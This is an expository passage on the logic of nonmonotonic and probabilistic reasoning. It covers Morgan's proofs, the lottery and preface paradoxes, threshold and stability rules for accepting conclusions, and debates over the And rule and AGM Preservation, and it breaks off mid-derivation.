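Morgan makes a stronger claim, that a rational nonmonotonic logic is impossible. He gives four proofs. The first concerns how acceptable a person finds different sets of statements. Write Γ ≤ Δ if she finds the statements in Γ, taken together, at most as acceptable as those in Δ, taken together. The ordering need not involve numbers, and some sets may not be comparable. Morgan makes three assumptions about it:

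- **Reflexivity:** Γ ≤ Γ.
- **Transitivity:** if Γ ≤ Δ and Δ ≤ Θ, then Γ ≤ Θ.
- **The subset principle:** if Δ contains everything in Γ, then Δ ≤ Γ. A theory that claims more is no easier to support, just as building a house and a garage is no easier than building the house.

A logic, for Morgan, is any collection L of such orderings, namely those that it counts as rational. He then makes two assumptions about how the consequence relation matches L:

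- **Soundness:** if Γ |~ A, then Γ ≤ {A} in every ordering in L.
- **Completeness:** if Γ ≤ {A} in every ordering in L, then Γ |~ A.

Now suppose that Γ |~ A, and add any further premises Δ.

1. By soundness, Γ ≤ {A} in every ordering in L.
2. By the subset principle, Γ ∪ Δ ≤ Γ in every ordering in L.
3. By transitivity, Γ ∪ Δ ≤ {A} in every ordering in L.
4. By completeness, Γ ∪ Δ |~ A.

The relation is therefore monotonic. The proof does not depend on which orderings are in L or on what the language contains, so adding operators to the language would not change this.

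### One ordering or all of them

Every step of the first proof still works if L contains just one ordering. So it is not enough to reply that a nonmonotonic relation belongs to one reasoner, who orders situations in one way, and does not have to suit every rational person.

The defender also has to reject Morgan's test of a good inference, which requires the conclusion to be at least as acceptable as the premises. In the big-stepped probabilities given earlier, "Tweety is a penguin" has a probability of 0.10, "Tweety flies" 0.62, and "Tweety does not fly" 0.38. If we order statements by these probabilities alone, "Tweety is a penguin" passes Morgan's test as a premise for both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly", because both are more acceptable than it is. "Tweety is a bird", which is certain in this example, supports neither.

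The test gives these results because it does not check whether the premise is relevant to the conclusion. It makes sense only if the conclusion must be at least as acceptable as the premises in *every* rational ordering. If the orderings come from all probability distributions, only deductive consequences pass, so the relation is monotonic. Preferential and probabilistic theories instead compare flying with not flying in situations where Tweety is a bird, and the subset principle does not settle that comparison.

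Morgan's second proof does use a conditional test. Let c(A, Γ) be a person's degree of belief in A given Γ, and suppose that Γ |~ A holds if c(A, Γ) is high enough for every rational c. Morgan assumes that a rational person who adds something to her background assumptions is still rational. Suppose she adds that Tweety is a penguin. Being told that Tweety is a bird then does not lead her to believe that Tweety flies. Since she is still rational, her degree of belief is a counterexample to "bird |~ flies".

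The reply about one reasoner applies directly here. Someone who has not heard that Tweety is a penguin may reasonably conclude from her own beliefs that Tweety flies. The fact that a better-informed person would not conclude this is no objection.

Morgan insists that logic is not psychology, and that what follows from what cannot depend on one person's beliefs. In System P, each relation |~ belongs to one ordering of situations and may be nonmonotonic, but the rules for deriving defaults from other defaults hold for all such orderings. These derivations are monotonic, since adding a default to the set never removes one already derived. Morgan is right about what holds for every reasoner, but it does not follow that a relation that holds for one reasoner is irrational.

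The other two proofs concern attempts to express nonmonotonic inference by a conditional sentence. The third shows that if the probability of "if B, then A" always equals the probability of A given B, then new evidence can never lower a probability. The fourth assumes Reflexivity and a form of Cut. It also assumes that Γ ∪ {B} |~ A exactly when Γ |~ "if B, then A". Suppose that Γ |~ A.

1. By Reflexivity, Γ ∪ {A, B} |~ A.
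2. So Γ ∪ {A} |~ "if B, then A".
3. By Cut, Γ |~ "if B, then A".
4. So Γ ∪ {B} |~ A, and the relation is monotonic.

System P avoids this result because it allows step 2 but not step 4. "If it is a penguin, it flies" normally holds of birds, in the weak sense that birds normally are not penguins, but this doesn't let a reasoner conclude that a penguin flies. Like Gärdenfors's result about the Ramsey test, these proofs limit what a conditional sentence can express, but they don't show that |~ is irrational.

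### Defaults as empirical assumptions

Morgan does not think people are irrational when they change their conclusions. On his account, a reasoner given Γ considers only some of the situations in which Γ is true, which he calls her *presupposed models*, and accepts whatever is true in all of them. When Sarah remembers the flu warning, she changes her picture of what shoppers will do and again deduces her conclusion. Morgan acknowledges that this resembles the theory of preferential models. His account also makes the relation between Γ and the reasoner's conclusions nonmonotonic, but he attributes this to how she selects the models, which he does not regard as a matter of logic.

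In one of his examples, the reasoner uses ranked hypotheses, as Nebel's investigator does. In order, they are: penguins do not fly, birds fly, and animals do not fly. If she hears only that Tweety is an animal, she concludes that Tweety does not fly. If she also hears that Tweety is a bird, she concludes that Tweety flies, but if she hears that Tweety is a penguin as well, she concludes that Tweety does not fly. Poole (1985) had also used ordinary deduction to reason with defaults, and Morgan quotes Poole's later remark that default reasoning is "not a problem with logic, but with how logic is used".

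Morgan does not explain where the three hypotheses come from, but he claims that they are empirical, part of people's rough knowledge of biology or physics, and that researchers should state them openly and test them. A reasoner who ignores some possibilities is betting that they will not occur. In another of his methods, the reasoner bases this bet on all the individuals she knows of that share every property she has been told Tweety has. She predicts that Tweety flies if more than half of them do, and makes no prediction if she knows of none.

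This claim is more convincing than Morgan's proofs and does not depend on them. The rules of System P are as compatible with "birds do not fly" as with "birds fly", so a reasoner needs evidence from outside the logic to choose between them. The claim does not cover every default, since a court's presumption of innocence is not a prediction. It also does not cover rules such as Cautious Monotony, which are not about birds and which people defend by argument rather than observation.

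Morgan also thinks that a reasoner's conclusions can depend on what she stands to gain or lose. Suppose that someone knows only that Tweety is a bird and has to say whether Tweety can fly. She should say "yes" if she will win $10,000 for a correct "yes" and can lose nothing, but "no" if she will have to pay $10,000 for an incorrect "yes" and can win nothing. But a person who says "no" only to avoid the risk of paying has not concluded that Tweety cannot fly, because the payments give her a reason to choose an answer but are not evidence about Tweety.

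## Whether accepted conclusions may be combined

Theories of nonmonotonic reasoning disagree most sharply about whether accepted conclusions may be combined. The And rule of System P says that if two conclusions may each be drawn, they may be drawn together. Theories based on normality, ranks or belief revision include this rule. The threshold rule, which accepts every proposition whose probability exceeds a fixed level, violates it. In an example from Kyburg, a Frisbee captain has enough reason to accept that John is under six feet tall, and enough to accept that he weighs more than 250 pounds, but not enough to accept both together.

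### The lottery and the preface

Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and a reasoner accepts any claim with a probability above 0.95. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so she accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. If she may combine these conclusions, she must accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts her knowledge that one will win.

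She exceeds her tolerance for error long before the hundredth ticket. The probability that tickets 1 to 4 all lose is 0.96, which is high enough, but adding a fifth ticket lowers it to 0.95, which is not. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough lottery recreates the problem. Kyburg first presented this *lottery paradox* in 1959, using a million tickets. As Makinson (2012) recounts in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Kyburg joked that people who insist on the And rule everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis", and concluded that we must give up the rule or at least qualify it.

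Makinson discovered a related paradox in 1964, when he was a graduate student reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. The author presumably believed each statement in the book, but he admitted in the preface that some errors must remain. His beliefs were therefore inconsistent, though each was reasonable. Suppose a book makes 300 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and the errors are independent. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.95, the author should accept every claim and also accept that at least one is false.

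The *preface paradox* does not depend on these figures, since an author can reasonably expect errors without assigning any probabilities. Makinson concluded that holding inconsistent beliefs can be rational. This fits well with Kyburg's conclusion, because someone who does not combine her beliefs never has to accept an outright contradiction.

One could instead believe only what is certain, but Kyburg replied that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

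### A reasoner that expects some of its defaults to fail

Default reasoning leads to the same difficulty without probabilities. Perlis's *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* describes a reasoner with two abilities that an intelligent program ought to have. It remembers which default conclusions it has drawn and still holds, and it knows that defaults sometimes fail, so it believes at least one of those conclusions is false. Perlis proves that its beliefs are inconsistent, because it believes each of the conclusions B₁ to Bₙ and also believes ¬(B₁ ∧ ... ∧ Bₙ).

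The reasoner has to be able to list its conclusions. Perlis points out that believing "some of my beliefs are false" doesn't by itself make a person inconsistent, as Israel had suggested it did in 1980, because she may have no way to tell that a given list contains all her beliefs. A record of past default conclusions removes that obstacle.

In Perlis's example, a zookeeper has recorded 1,000 birds as healthy and able to fly. He would defend each entry, so he won't leave any cage open or ask the vet to examine any particular bird. But he also grants that some entries are wrong, and he worries when the vet is late because he believes that some of the birds are ill. Each reaction is sensible, even though his beliefs are jointly inconsistent.

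The early logics avoid the contradiction by giving up the useful conclusions. If the zookeeper adds the fact that at least one of the 1,000 birds cannot fly, Reiter's default logic gives 1,000 extensions, each with a different flightless bird, so a skeptical reasoner cannot conclude that any particular bird flies. Likewise, in circumscription, once we add that some bird does not fly, we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies, since Tweety may be that bird. Both logics also imply that exactly one bird cannot fly, although the zookeeper said only that at least one cannot.

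Perlis would let programs hold inconsistent beliefs temporarily. When a program detects conflicting conclusions, it should check where they came from and, if necessary, treat them as guesses again.

### Giving up And

The best argument for Kyburg's answer is that a conclusion is secure only if its premises are all true together. Kyburg (1986) therefore holds in *Knowledge and Uncertainty* that we need a reason to accept the conjunction of the premises as well as a reason to accept each one. His practical corpus contains "A and B" only if that statement is itself probable enough. It also contains everything that follows from any single statement in it, because a consequence is at least as probable as the statement that implies it.

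An example in Kyburg's *The Logic of Risky Knowledge* shows that And can fail even when the conclusions are consistent. An urn contains 100 balls, one of them black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If we tolerate a 1% risk of error, we may accept that the first ball is not black, and likewise the second. But the probability that at least one is black is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, so accepting that neither is black would nearly double the risk we agreed to. A theory that only prevents contradictions does not deal with this case.

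Kyburg does allow some combination. If the practical corpus requires a probability of 0.95, he suggests requiring about 0.975, the square root of 0.95, for the evidence behind it. We can then combine any two statements of evidence, though not necessarily three, into one practical conclusion if their errors are independent.

Makinson makes a similar compromise. He calls And a "lossy" rule because each use can lower the probability of the conclusion a little. Gilio's bounds limit this loss, whereas under Monotony, adding a premise can reduce a conclusion's probability from nearly 1 to zero in one step. Makinson would therefore use And sparingly, starting from very probable premises. He would tolerate an inconsistency if it takes many beliefs to produce it and removing it would have serious drawbacks. The book of 300 claims, for instance, could keep only five of them if it were to have a probability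 above 0.95 of containing no errors.

Some logicians reject And even for reasoning without numbers. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, makes its rejection a requirement on any logic of what is likely. In a fair lottery with three tickets, consider these statements:

- Ticket 1 will lose.
- Ticket 2 will lose.
- Ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win.

Each of the three conclusions has a probability of 2/3, and any two of them could be true together, but all three could not. Billington therefore requires any two plausible conclusions to be consistent with each other, but does not require this of any three. His argument assumes that "likely" means roughly "more often than not", so it does not refute someone who uses "normally" to mean what is true in all the most normal situations.

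Kyburg's answer makes flat conclusions somewhat less convenient. The reasoner can still combine "Tweety flies" with a fact she is certain of and infer that Tweety's pen needs a roof. But to use two uncertain conclusions together, she has to go back to the evidence and work out how probable it is that both are true. Kyburg conceded that nobody had found a generally accepted way to handle this.

### Rules that hold at every threshold

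Without And, a reasoner still has some logic left. Hawthorne and Makinson (2007), in *The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference*, studied the rules that hold for every probability distribution and every threshold. Reflexivity, Left Logical Equivalence and Right Weakening do. And, Or, Cut and Cautious Monotony do not, but three weaker rules hold:

- **Very Cautious Monotony:** if A |~ B ∧ C, then A ∧ B |~ C.
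- **Exclusive Or:** if A |~ C and B |~ C, and A and B cannot both be true, then A ∨ B |~ C.
- **Weak And:** if A |~ B and A ∧ ¬C |~ C, then A |~ B ∧ C.

The first holds because P(C | A ∧ B) is at least P(B ∧ C | A). Exclusive Or holds because, when A and B cannot both be true, the probability of C given A ∨ B is an average of its probabilities given A and given B, so it cannot be lower than both. The second premise of Weak And requires C to be probable given A ∧ ¬C, which is possible only if A ∧ ¬C has a probability of zero. The rule therefore lets a reasoner combine an accepted conclusion with a certainty, such as "ticket 1 will lose" with "one ticket will win".

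Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that these six rules yield every rule with finitely many premises that holds at every threshold. In 2009 Paris and Simmonds proved them wrong by finding an infinite family of further rules, which together with the six make a complete set. One of the simplest concerns three possibilities that exclude one another. Suppose we may conclude that a bird sings if we learn that it is a robin or a wren, and also if we learn that it is a robin or a finch, and also if we learn that it is a wren or a finch. Then we may conclude that it sings if we learn only that it is one of the three. This holds because adding up the birds in the three pairs counts each bird twice. If more than 95% of the birds in each pair sing, then so do more than 95% of the doubled total, and therefore more than 95% of the birds in the three species together.

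Égré and Ripley (2024) report in *Probabilistic consequence relations* that if validity requires the conclusion to be above the threshold whenever all the premises are, fewer arguments are valid than in classical logic.

Adams avoids this loss because his definition does not fix a threshold, but he still cannot accept the lottery conclusions. If one of the 100 tickets must win, their probabilities of losing cannot all be above 0.99, so the 100 conclusions are inconsistent, in his sense, with there being a winner.

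### Rejecting the lottery conclusions

Other philosophers keep the And rule but accept fewer conclusions. Pollock accepts none of the 100 conclusions about losing tickets. From "tickets 2 to 100 will lose" and "one ticket will win", it follows that ticket 1 will win. Pollock holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest step, so he considers this argument as strong as the one for "ticket 1 will lose". The same is true of every other ticket, and nothing favours one ticket over another, so the arguments defeat one another and the reasoner should accept none of their conclusions. Pollock calls this *collective defeat*.

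This answer treats all the tickets alike and leaves a consistent set of beliefs that the reasoner can combine freely. It also matches what many people say before the draw, that their own tickets will *probably* lose. But the probability that ticket 1 will win is only 0.01, and Pollock can call the argument that it will win strong only by ignoring how the small risks in its 99 uncertain premises add up. Kyburg rejects the rule And because those risks do add up.

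Collective defeat can also spread to conclusions unrelated to lotteries. Suppose the probability that Tweety flies is 0.96, independently of which of the 100 tickets wins. For each ticket, consider the statement "either Tweety does not fly or this ticket will lose". Its probability is 1 − 0.96 × 0.01, or about 0.99. Since one ticket will win, the 100 statements together imply that Tweety does not fly, and by Pollock's measure this argument is stronger than the one for "Tweety flies". Pollock blocks it by allowing statistical arguments only about properties he calls *projectible*, which exclude artificial "either-or" properties. He then has to say which properties are projectible, which is a long-standing problem in the philosophy of science.

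In the lottery, learning that the other 99 tickets have lost makes it certain that the last one wins, but in the preface case, learning that the other 299 claims in the book are true leaves the probability of the last claim at 0.99, if the errors are independent. Pollock used a difference of this kind to argue that the author's claims do not defeat one another.

The philosopher Martin Smith rejects the lottery conclusions for another reason. On his account, evidence supports a conclusion only if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the conclusion false than for both to be true. He calls this *normic support*. If ticket 17 wins, there is nothing to explain, since some ticket had to win and this one was as likely as any other. Its winning would be no less normal than its losing, so the odds alone do not justify believing that it will lose.

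By contrast, suppose a sign on a shop door gives the closing time as six. If the shop closes at another time, there must be an explanation, such as an out-of-date sign. A customer may therefore accept that the shop closes at six, even if signs of this kind are wrong more than 1% of the time. So a conclusion with normic support can be less probable than a lottery conclusion without it.

Smith's account satisfies And because, as in the theory of preferential models, its conclusions are what is true in all the most normal situations. Each of the 100 tickets wins in some of those situations. The account explains well why the odds before a draw seem a different kind of evidence from a report of the result. But if an error in any of the author's 300 claims would need an explanation, the account lets him conclude that the book has no errors, although the probability of that is only 0.05. The account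 also makes it hard to justify conclusions from samples. An unlucky random sample of walnuts needs no more explanation than a winning ticket, so a reasoner could not use the 95% figure alone to conclude what proportion of the barrel is broken.

### Accepting only what stays probable

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both And and a connection with probability. Mierzewski (2025) sets out his rule in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*. A proposition X is *stable* at a level t, where t is at least 1/2, if

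P(X | E) > t for every E that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero.

The reasoner accepts the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. Such a proposition always exists when there are finitely many situations. Her beliefs satisfy the And rule because they all follow from one proposition. They are also resilient, since no evidence compatible with that proposition can lower its probability to t or below.

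We can check whether X is stable by considering the worst possible evidence for it. This evidence rules out every situation in which X is true except one, w, and rules out none in which X is false. To survive it, every such w must satisfy

P(w) > t / (1 − t) × P(¬X).

If t is 1/2, each situation in which X is true must be more probable than all those in which X is false put together.

In a fair 100-ticket lottery, only certainties pass this test. An X that is not certain must rule out a win by at least one ticket, so P(¬X) is at least 0.01. But each outcome that X allows has a probability of 0.01, which is not greater than P(¬X). For example, learning that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has won lowers the probability that ticket 1 lost from 0.99 to 1/2.

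This result depends on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two situations, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, so "Ticket 1 will lose" is stable and she accepts it. A finer division can also remove a belief. If she asks only whether Tweety flies, and the probability that it does is 0.96, "Tweety flies" is stable. If she also asks which of the 100 tickets will win, each situation in which Tweety flies has a probability of 0.0096. This is less than the 0.04 probability that Tweety does not fly, so she can no longer accept that Tweety flies. Learning that "either Tweety does not fly or ticket 1 won" would undermine the belief, though nobody is likely to report this.

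Leitgeb accepts that what a person believes depends on which possibilities she is distinguishing. It does seem natural to answer "will this ticket lose?" and "which ticket will win?" differently. But someone who asks the first question about each of the 100 tickets in turn will conclude each time that the ticket will lose. She avoids the contradiction only if she does not carry her answers from one question to another, which comes close to Kyburg's restriction on And.

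The rule can be severe in the case of the preface. Suppose the author treats every combination of true and false claims as a separate situation. He can then accept only that not all 300 claims are false, because any stronger proposition allows some combination that is less probable than all the combinations it excludes put together.

Mierzewski also notes that the rule violates Or. Suppose a bird comes from one of 20 islands, all equally likely, and 95% of the birds on each island fly. With t at 1/2, a reasoner who learns which island the bird comes from concludes that it flies, whichever island it is. Before she learns this, if she distinguishes the islands, the probability that the bird comes from a given island and flies is 0.0475. This is less than the 0.05 probability that it does not fly, so she cannot conclude that it flies.

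Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly also keep And, with a rule that rejects any answer much less probable than the most probable one. In a fair lottery, this rule rejects nothing either.

### Thresholds at which And is safe

The threshold rule sometimes satisfies And. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when it does in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*. "Lockean" is a common name for the threshold rule, after the philosopher John Locke. In their version, there are finitely many situations, each with a probability above zero, and the reasoner accepts every proposition whose probability is at least λ, where λ is above 1/2.

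They proved that her beliefs contain all their own logical consequences if and only if she accepts some proposition ψ such that

1. she accepts nothing less probable than ψ; and
2. each situation in which ψ is true is more probable than all the situations in which ψ is false put together.

The second condition is Leitgeb's test with t set to 1/2. In his later, looser theory, a person may choose any stable proposition as her strongest belief, and choosing one amounts to choosing a threshold.

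Flaminio and colleagues also proved that a suitable threshold, other than one so high that only certainties pass, exists exactly when there is a *step*, a situation more probable than all the less probable ones together. Big-stepped distributions have steps throughout, but one is enough.

Their numerical example has four situations with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. We can think of them as the places where a lost dog may be: the kitchen, the garden, the garage and the street. The steps are at 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the owner accepts that the dog is in the kitchen, and everything that follows from this. With a threshold of 0.9, her strongest belief is that it is in the kitchen or the garden. The rule And holds with both thresholds.

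Raising the threshold can make And fail, as it does here when the threshold goes from 0.9 to 0.95. At 0.95, she accepts that the dog is not in the garage and that it is not in the street, but the probability that it is in neither place is only 0.9. The safe thresholds also depend on how many situations the strongest belief leaves open. If it leaves n open, its probability must be above n/(n + 1), which is about 0.952 for 20 situations. When all situations are equally probable, as in a fair lottery, And is safe only if the reasoner accepts nothing but certainties.

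Flaminio and colleagues then ask how she could accept a new proposition ψ while changing her probabilities as little as possible. If the probability of ψ is already at least λ, she changes nothing. Otherwise she raises it to exactly λ by multiplying the probability of each situation in which ψ is true by λ/P(ψ), and of every other situation by (1 − λ)/P(¬ψ). This is Jeffrey's rule with q set to λ. They prove that, of all the distributions that give ψ probability λ, this one is closest to the original by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

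After such a change, her beliefs contain all their consequences exactly when

P(ψ) < τλ / (1 − λ),

where P(ψ) is the original probability of ψ and τ is the original probability of the least probable situation in which ψ is true. For the dog, suppose that λ is 0.9 and that the owner hears one of two reports.

| The dog is in the | Before | After "garage or street" | After "kitchen or street" |
|---|---|---|---|
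| kitchen | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| garden | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| garage | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| street | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

In both cases τ is 0.05, so the limit is 0.45. "Garage or street" had a probability of 0.10, which is below the limit, and the And rule still holds after the first report. "Kitchen or street" had a probability of 0.65, which is above the limit. After the second report, she accepts "kitchen or street" at 0.90 and "kitchen or garden" at 0.92. Together they imply that the dog is in the kitchen, but she cannot accept that because its probability is only 0.83.

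These results let someone who knows the probabilities check whether she may combine her conclusions freely, but they do not help someone who has only a list of defaults.

### One conclusion at a time, or many together

The best answer depends on what people want the conclusions for. Someone deciding whether to buy ticket 17 needs only the conclusion that it will lose. The lottery organiser would need all 100 conclusions together to justify keeping no money for the prize, and relying on them would be disastrous. Similarly, the zookeeper can use "this bird flies" to decide about each cage, but he should not combine all 1,000 conclusions to justify dismissing the vet.

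Kyburg's rule works well when each decision depends on only one conclusion. It accepts everything that is probable enough, and the reasoner never needs to combine conclusions with And. The rules of Pollock, Smith and Leitgeb would keep her from drawing useful conclusions about single lottery tickets, though Leitgeb's would allow them if she asked about each ticket separately.

An engineer who designs a bridge from 50 measurements needs them all to be right together, so she has a better reason to want the rule And. She can use it in arguments of limited length if she sets a stricter standard for accepting each measurement. To keep the total risk of error at or below 5%, however the errors are related, she can require a probability of at least 0.999 for each one. By that standard, she does not accept that any particular ticket in a lottery of 100 will lose. In a lottery of 10,000 tickets, she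 accepts that each one will lose, and the probability that any 50 of them will all lose is 0.995. To reach a contradiction, she would have to combine all 10,000 conclusions, far more than the 50 her standard allows.

A reasoner has to decide in advance how many uncertain premises an argument may use and how much risk its conclusion may carry. System P does not limit how many conclusions she may combine, and a default such as "birds fly" specifies neither limit.

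## Whether conclusions survive evidence compatible with them

A reasoner also needs to know which new evidence should make her give up a conclusion. Under AGM's *Preservation*, the principle that conflicts with the Ramsey test, she keeps all her beliefs if the evidence is consistent with everything she believes. Rational Monotony extends this to what she *would* believe after learning A. If those beliefs do not rule out B, she must keep all of them on learning A and B together.

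### The case for keeping every belief

One argument that conclusions should survive compatible evidence is AGM's guiding idea that a reasoner should not give up information unnecessarily. Evidence that contradicts none of her beliefs gives her no logical reason to drop any of them.

Another argument starts by ranking situations into levels of plausibility, as in a ranked model. Suppose the reasoner believes whatever is true in every situation on the top level. If she has not ruled out a piece of news, it is true in at least one of these situations. Learning it removes the top-level situations where it is false, and her beliefs are true in all that remain. To give up a belief, she would have to turn to a situation on a lower level while a more plausible one was still available.

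Rational Monotony also saves a reasoner work. If she believes that Tweety flies and has no opinion about Tweety's colour, she can learn the colour without reconsidering whether Tweety flies. Rational closure satisfies Rational Monotony, so it saves its users the same work.

### Verdi, Bizet and Satie

Lin presents a counterexample to Preservation involving three composers. A reasoner believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She then learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. She no longer knows whether both are Italian or both are French, but she still believes that Satie is French, since the evidence didn't concern him. Next she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is consistent with her beliefs, because Verdi may be French. But all three composers now share a nationality and she can't tell which, so she stops believing that Satie is French. This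 violates Preservation, yet she seems perfectly rational.

Lin shows that an ordering of situations can produce this behaviour. Suppose each composer is either French or Italian. One situation is more plausible than another if the original beliefs it makes false are only some of those the other makes false. The table lists the four situations that remain after the first piece of news.

| Verdi and Bizet | Satie | Original beliefs that are false | After the first news | After the second news |
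|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | Verdi's nationality | Open | Open |
| Italian | French | Bizet's nationality | Open | Impossible |
| French | Italian | Verdi's and Satie's | Dismissed | Impossible |
| Italian | Italian | Bizet's and Satie's | Dismissed | Open |

She first dismisses the last situation because the second is better. Once the second becomes impossible, no remaining situation is better than the last, because an error about Verdi is not among the errors about Bizet and Satie. The situations can't be sorted into ranked levels because some pairs are not comparable.

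Lin adapted the example from Stalnaker, who had used it against Rational Monotony. Stalnaker's version compares two things the reasoner might learn while holding her three original beliefs. If she learned only that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she would still believe that Satie is French, and would leave open whether Verdi and Satie are compatriots. If she learned at once that Verdi is a compatriot of both Bizet and Satie, she would not believe that Satie is French. This violates Rational Monotony but not Preservation, because in both cases the new information contradicts her original beliefs. In Lin's version, she learns the two facts one after the other, and the second contradicts nothing she believes when she learns it.

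### Explaining the example away

A defender of AGM can say that the reasoner should have kept her belief about Satie. It is more plausible that all three composers are French than that all three are Italian, because she would have been wrong about only one of them rather than two. Suppose each of her original beliefs had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. After both pieces of news, the probability that Satie is French is still 0.95.

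This reply depends on the figures. Suppose instead that the chances of error were 1% for Verdi, 3% for Bizet and 10% for Satie. The probability that Satie is French is 0.90 after the first news and about 0.75 after the second. Someone who accepts whatever is at least 85% probable would hold all three original beliefs, keep the one about Satie after the first news and drop it after the second, just as Lin describes. So the example shows that a reasonable person may give up the belief, though not that everyone in this position should.

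Another reply is to weaken the principle. Lin argues that Preservation can't be a condition on being rational at each moment. Suppose a man once believed A, learned an unrelated fact B, and for no good reason switched to believing not-A. He now remembers this mistake and learns another unrelated fact, C. Preservation requires him to keep believing not-A, but he would do better to correct his mistake. Defenders of the principle can instead restrict it to perfectly rational people who have never made such a mistake, apply it to whole strategies for changing beliefs, or add the condition "other things being equal". Lin observes that, with any of these changes, someone must still explain what the principle requires of ordinary people. The composers remain a problem for the version about perfect rationality, since nothing in the story suggests an earlier mistake. The version with "other things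 being equal" can allow for them, but its defenders must then explain when other things are not equal.

### Evidence that weakens a belief without contradicting it

Preservation is hardest to defend when a reasoner accepts conclusions at some risk of error. Suppose a series of draws from a bag has given her barely enough evidence to believe that most of the balls are red. If the next ball is black, that is consistent with her belief but is evidence against it, and she may reasonably go back to having no opinion.

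Lin and Kelly (2012) give an example in which new evidence removes the main reason for a belief, in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*. At most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot has shown us car keys and a driving licence. Let *a* be "Nogot owns a Ford", *b* "Havit owns a Ford" and *c* "neither owns a Ford", and suppose their probabilities are 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16.

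Suppose that Lin and Kelly's rule rejects a possibility when the most likely one is more than three times as probable. Here *a* is 3.25 times as probable as *c* but less than twice as probable as *b*, so we reject *c* and believe that one of the two friends owns a Ford. When we learn that Nogot was only pretending, the probabilities of *b* and *c* rise to 2/3 and 1/3. Now *b* is the most likely possibility but only twice as probable as *c*, so we can no longer reject *c*, and we lose the belief that somebody owns a Ford. Under Preservation, we would keep that belief and conclude that Havit owns one, though Havit has done nothing to suggest it.

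The rule can also be stated as an ordering, in which one possibility is more plausible than another if it is more than three times as probable. In the Ford example, *a* is more plausible than *c*, but *b* is not comparable with either. New information rules out some possibilities and leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the reasoner can keep using the same ordering without the probabilities. She believes that one of the most plausible remaining possibilities is true. Her conclusions obey System P but not always Rational Monotony. Mierzewski cites a proof by Lin that the rules of System P are exactly the ones that this method guarantees.

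However, Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, point out a serious drawback of the rule, which is that it allows belief in propositions with arbitrarily low probability. Suppose one person holds four of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 96 others hold one each. The first person is four times as likely to win as anyone else, so under the rule, one rejects the possibility that anyone else will win and believes that this person will, at a probability of 0.04. The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed the rule before Lin and Kelly but rejected it because it lacked a justification from decision theory. Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, describes an account that also compares the answers to a question but requires every belief to be sufficiently probable. Its principles are much weaker than AGM's but stronger than those of the threshold rule.

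### The impossibility theorem

Lin and Kelly also proved that the trouble is not peculiar to their rule. They ask for an acceptance rule that *tracks* conditioning. This means that a reasoner reaches the same beliefs whether she first accepts conclusions and then revises them, or first updates her probabilities on the news and then accepts conclusions. They call a rule *sensible* if it meets four conditions:

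1. **It is not skeptical.** For each complete answer to the question, there is some range of probabilities, and not just isolated points, over which the rule accepts that answer.
2. **It is not opinionated.** There is also some range over which its strongest conclusion is an incomplete answer, such as "*a* or *b*".
3. **It is consistent.** It never accepts a contradiction.
4. **It is corner-monotone.** If it accepts an answer, it still does so when the probabilities move in a straight line towards certainty in that answer.

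The theorem is that if a question has at least three complete answers, no sensible rule that tracks conditioning satisfies both Preservation and *Inclusion*. Inclusion is AGM's third postulate, which lets a reasoner add only what follows from her old beliefs and the new evidence. So for such questions, no sensible rule can both obey AGM and track Bayesian conditioning.

The proof shows that when only two answers remain, a rule that satisfies both AGM and tracking must choose between them at every ratio of their probabilities, with at most one exception. A rule that accepts "*a* or *b*" over a range of probabilities suspends judgment between the two at many ratios, so it cannot satisfy both AGM and tracking.

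Two simple rules satisfy AGM and track conditioning, but each violates another condition. Accepting only certainties is skeptical. Always accepting the likeliest answer is opinionated, because with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 it means accepting the first answer even though that answer is probably false. Someone who wants AGM could dispute the need to match conditioning exactly, but the other conditions are hard to give up for anyone who wants to accept more than certainties without being reckless.

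### Thresholds and the number 0.618

Shear and Fitelson compare AGM with a reasoner who, after learning E, believes X exactly when P(X | E) is at least a fixed threshold t. Her beliefs always satisfy Inclusion. Shear and Fitelson set the lottery paradox aside by considering only reasoners whose initial beliefs are consistent and contain all their consequences. Preservation is then the only one of AGM's six basic postulates that marks a genuine disagreement about how beliefs should change.

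In one example, an urn holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. An object is drawn at random, and the reasoner's threshold for belief is a probability of 0.85. Apart from logical truths, she believes only that the object is not a red square, which has a probability of 0.9. When she learns that the object is red, this probability falls to 2/3 and she drops the belief. Under AGM, she would keep it and conclude that the object is a red circle.

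Such a conflict can arise only if the threshold is above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. To see why, suppose she believes X, E is consistent with her beliefs, and learning E makes her stop believing X.

1. She did not already believe E. Otherwise she would also have believed "X and E", so P(X | E) would have been at least t. Therefore P(E) < t.
2. She did not believe "if E, then not X", since together with X it would have ruled out E. The probability of that conditional is 1 − P(X and E), so P(X and E) > 1 − t.
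3. She no longer believes X after learning E, so P(X and E) < t × P(E), which by step 1 is less than t².
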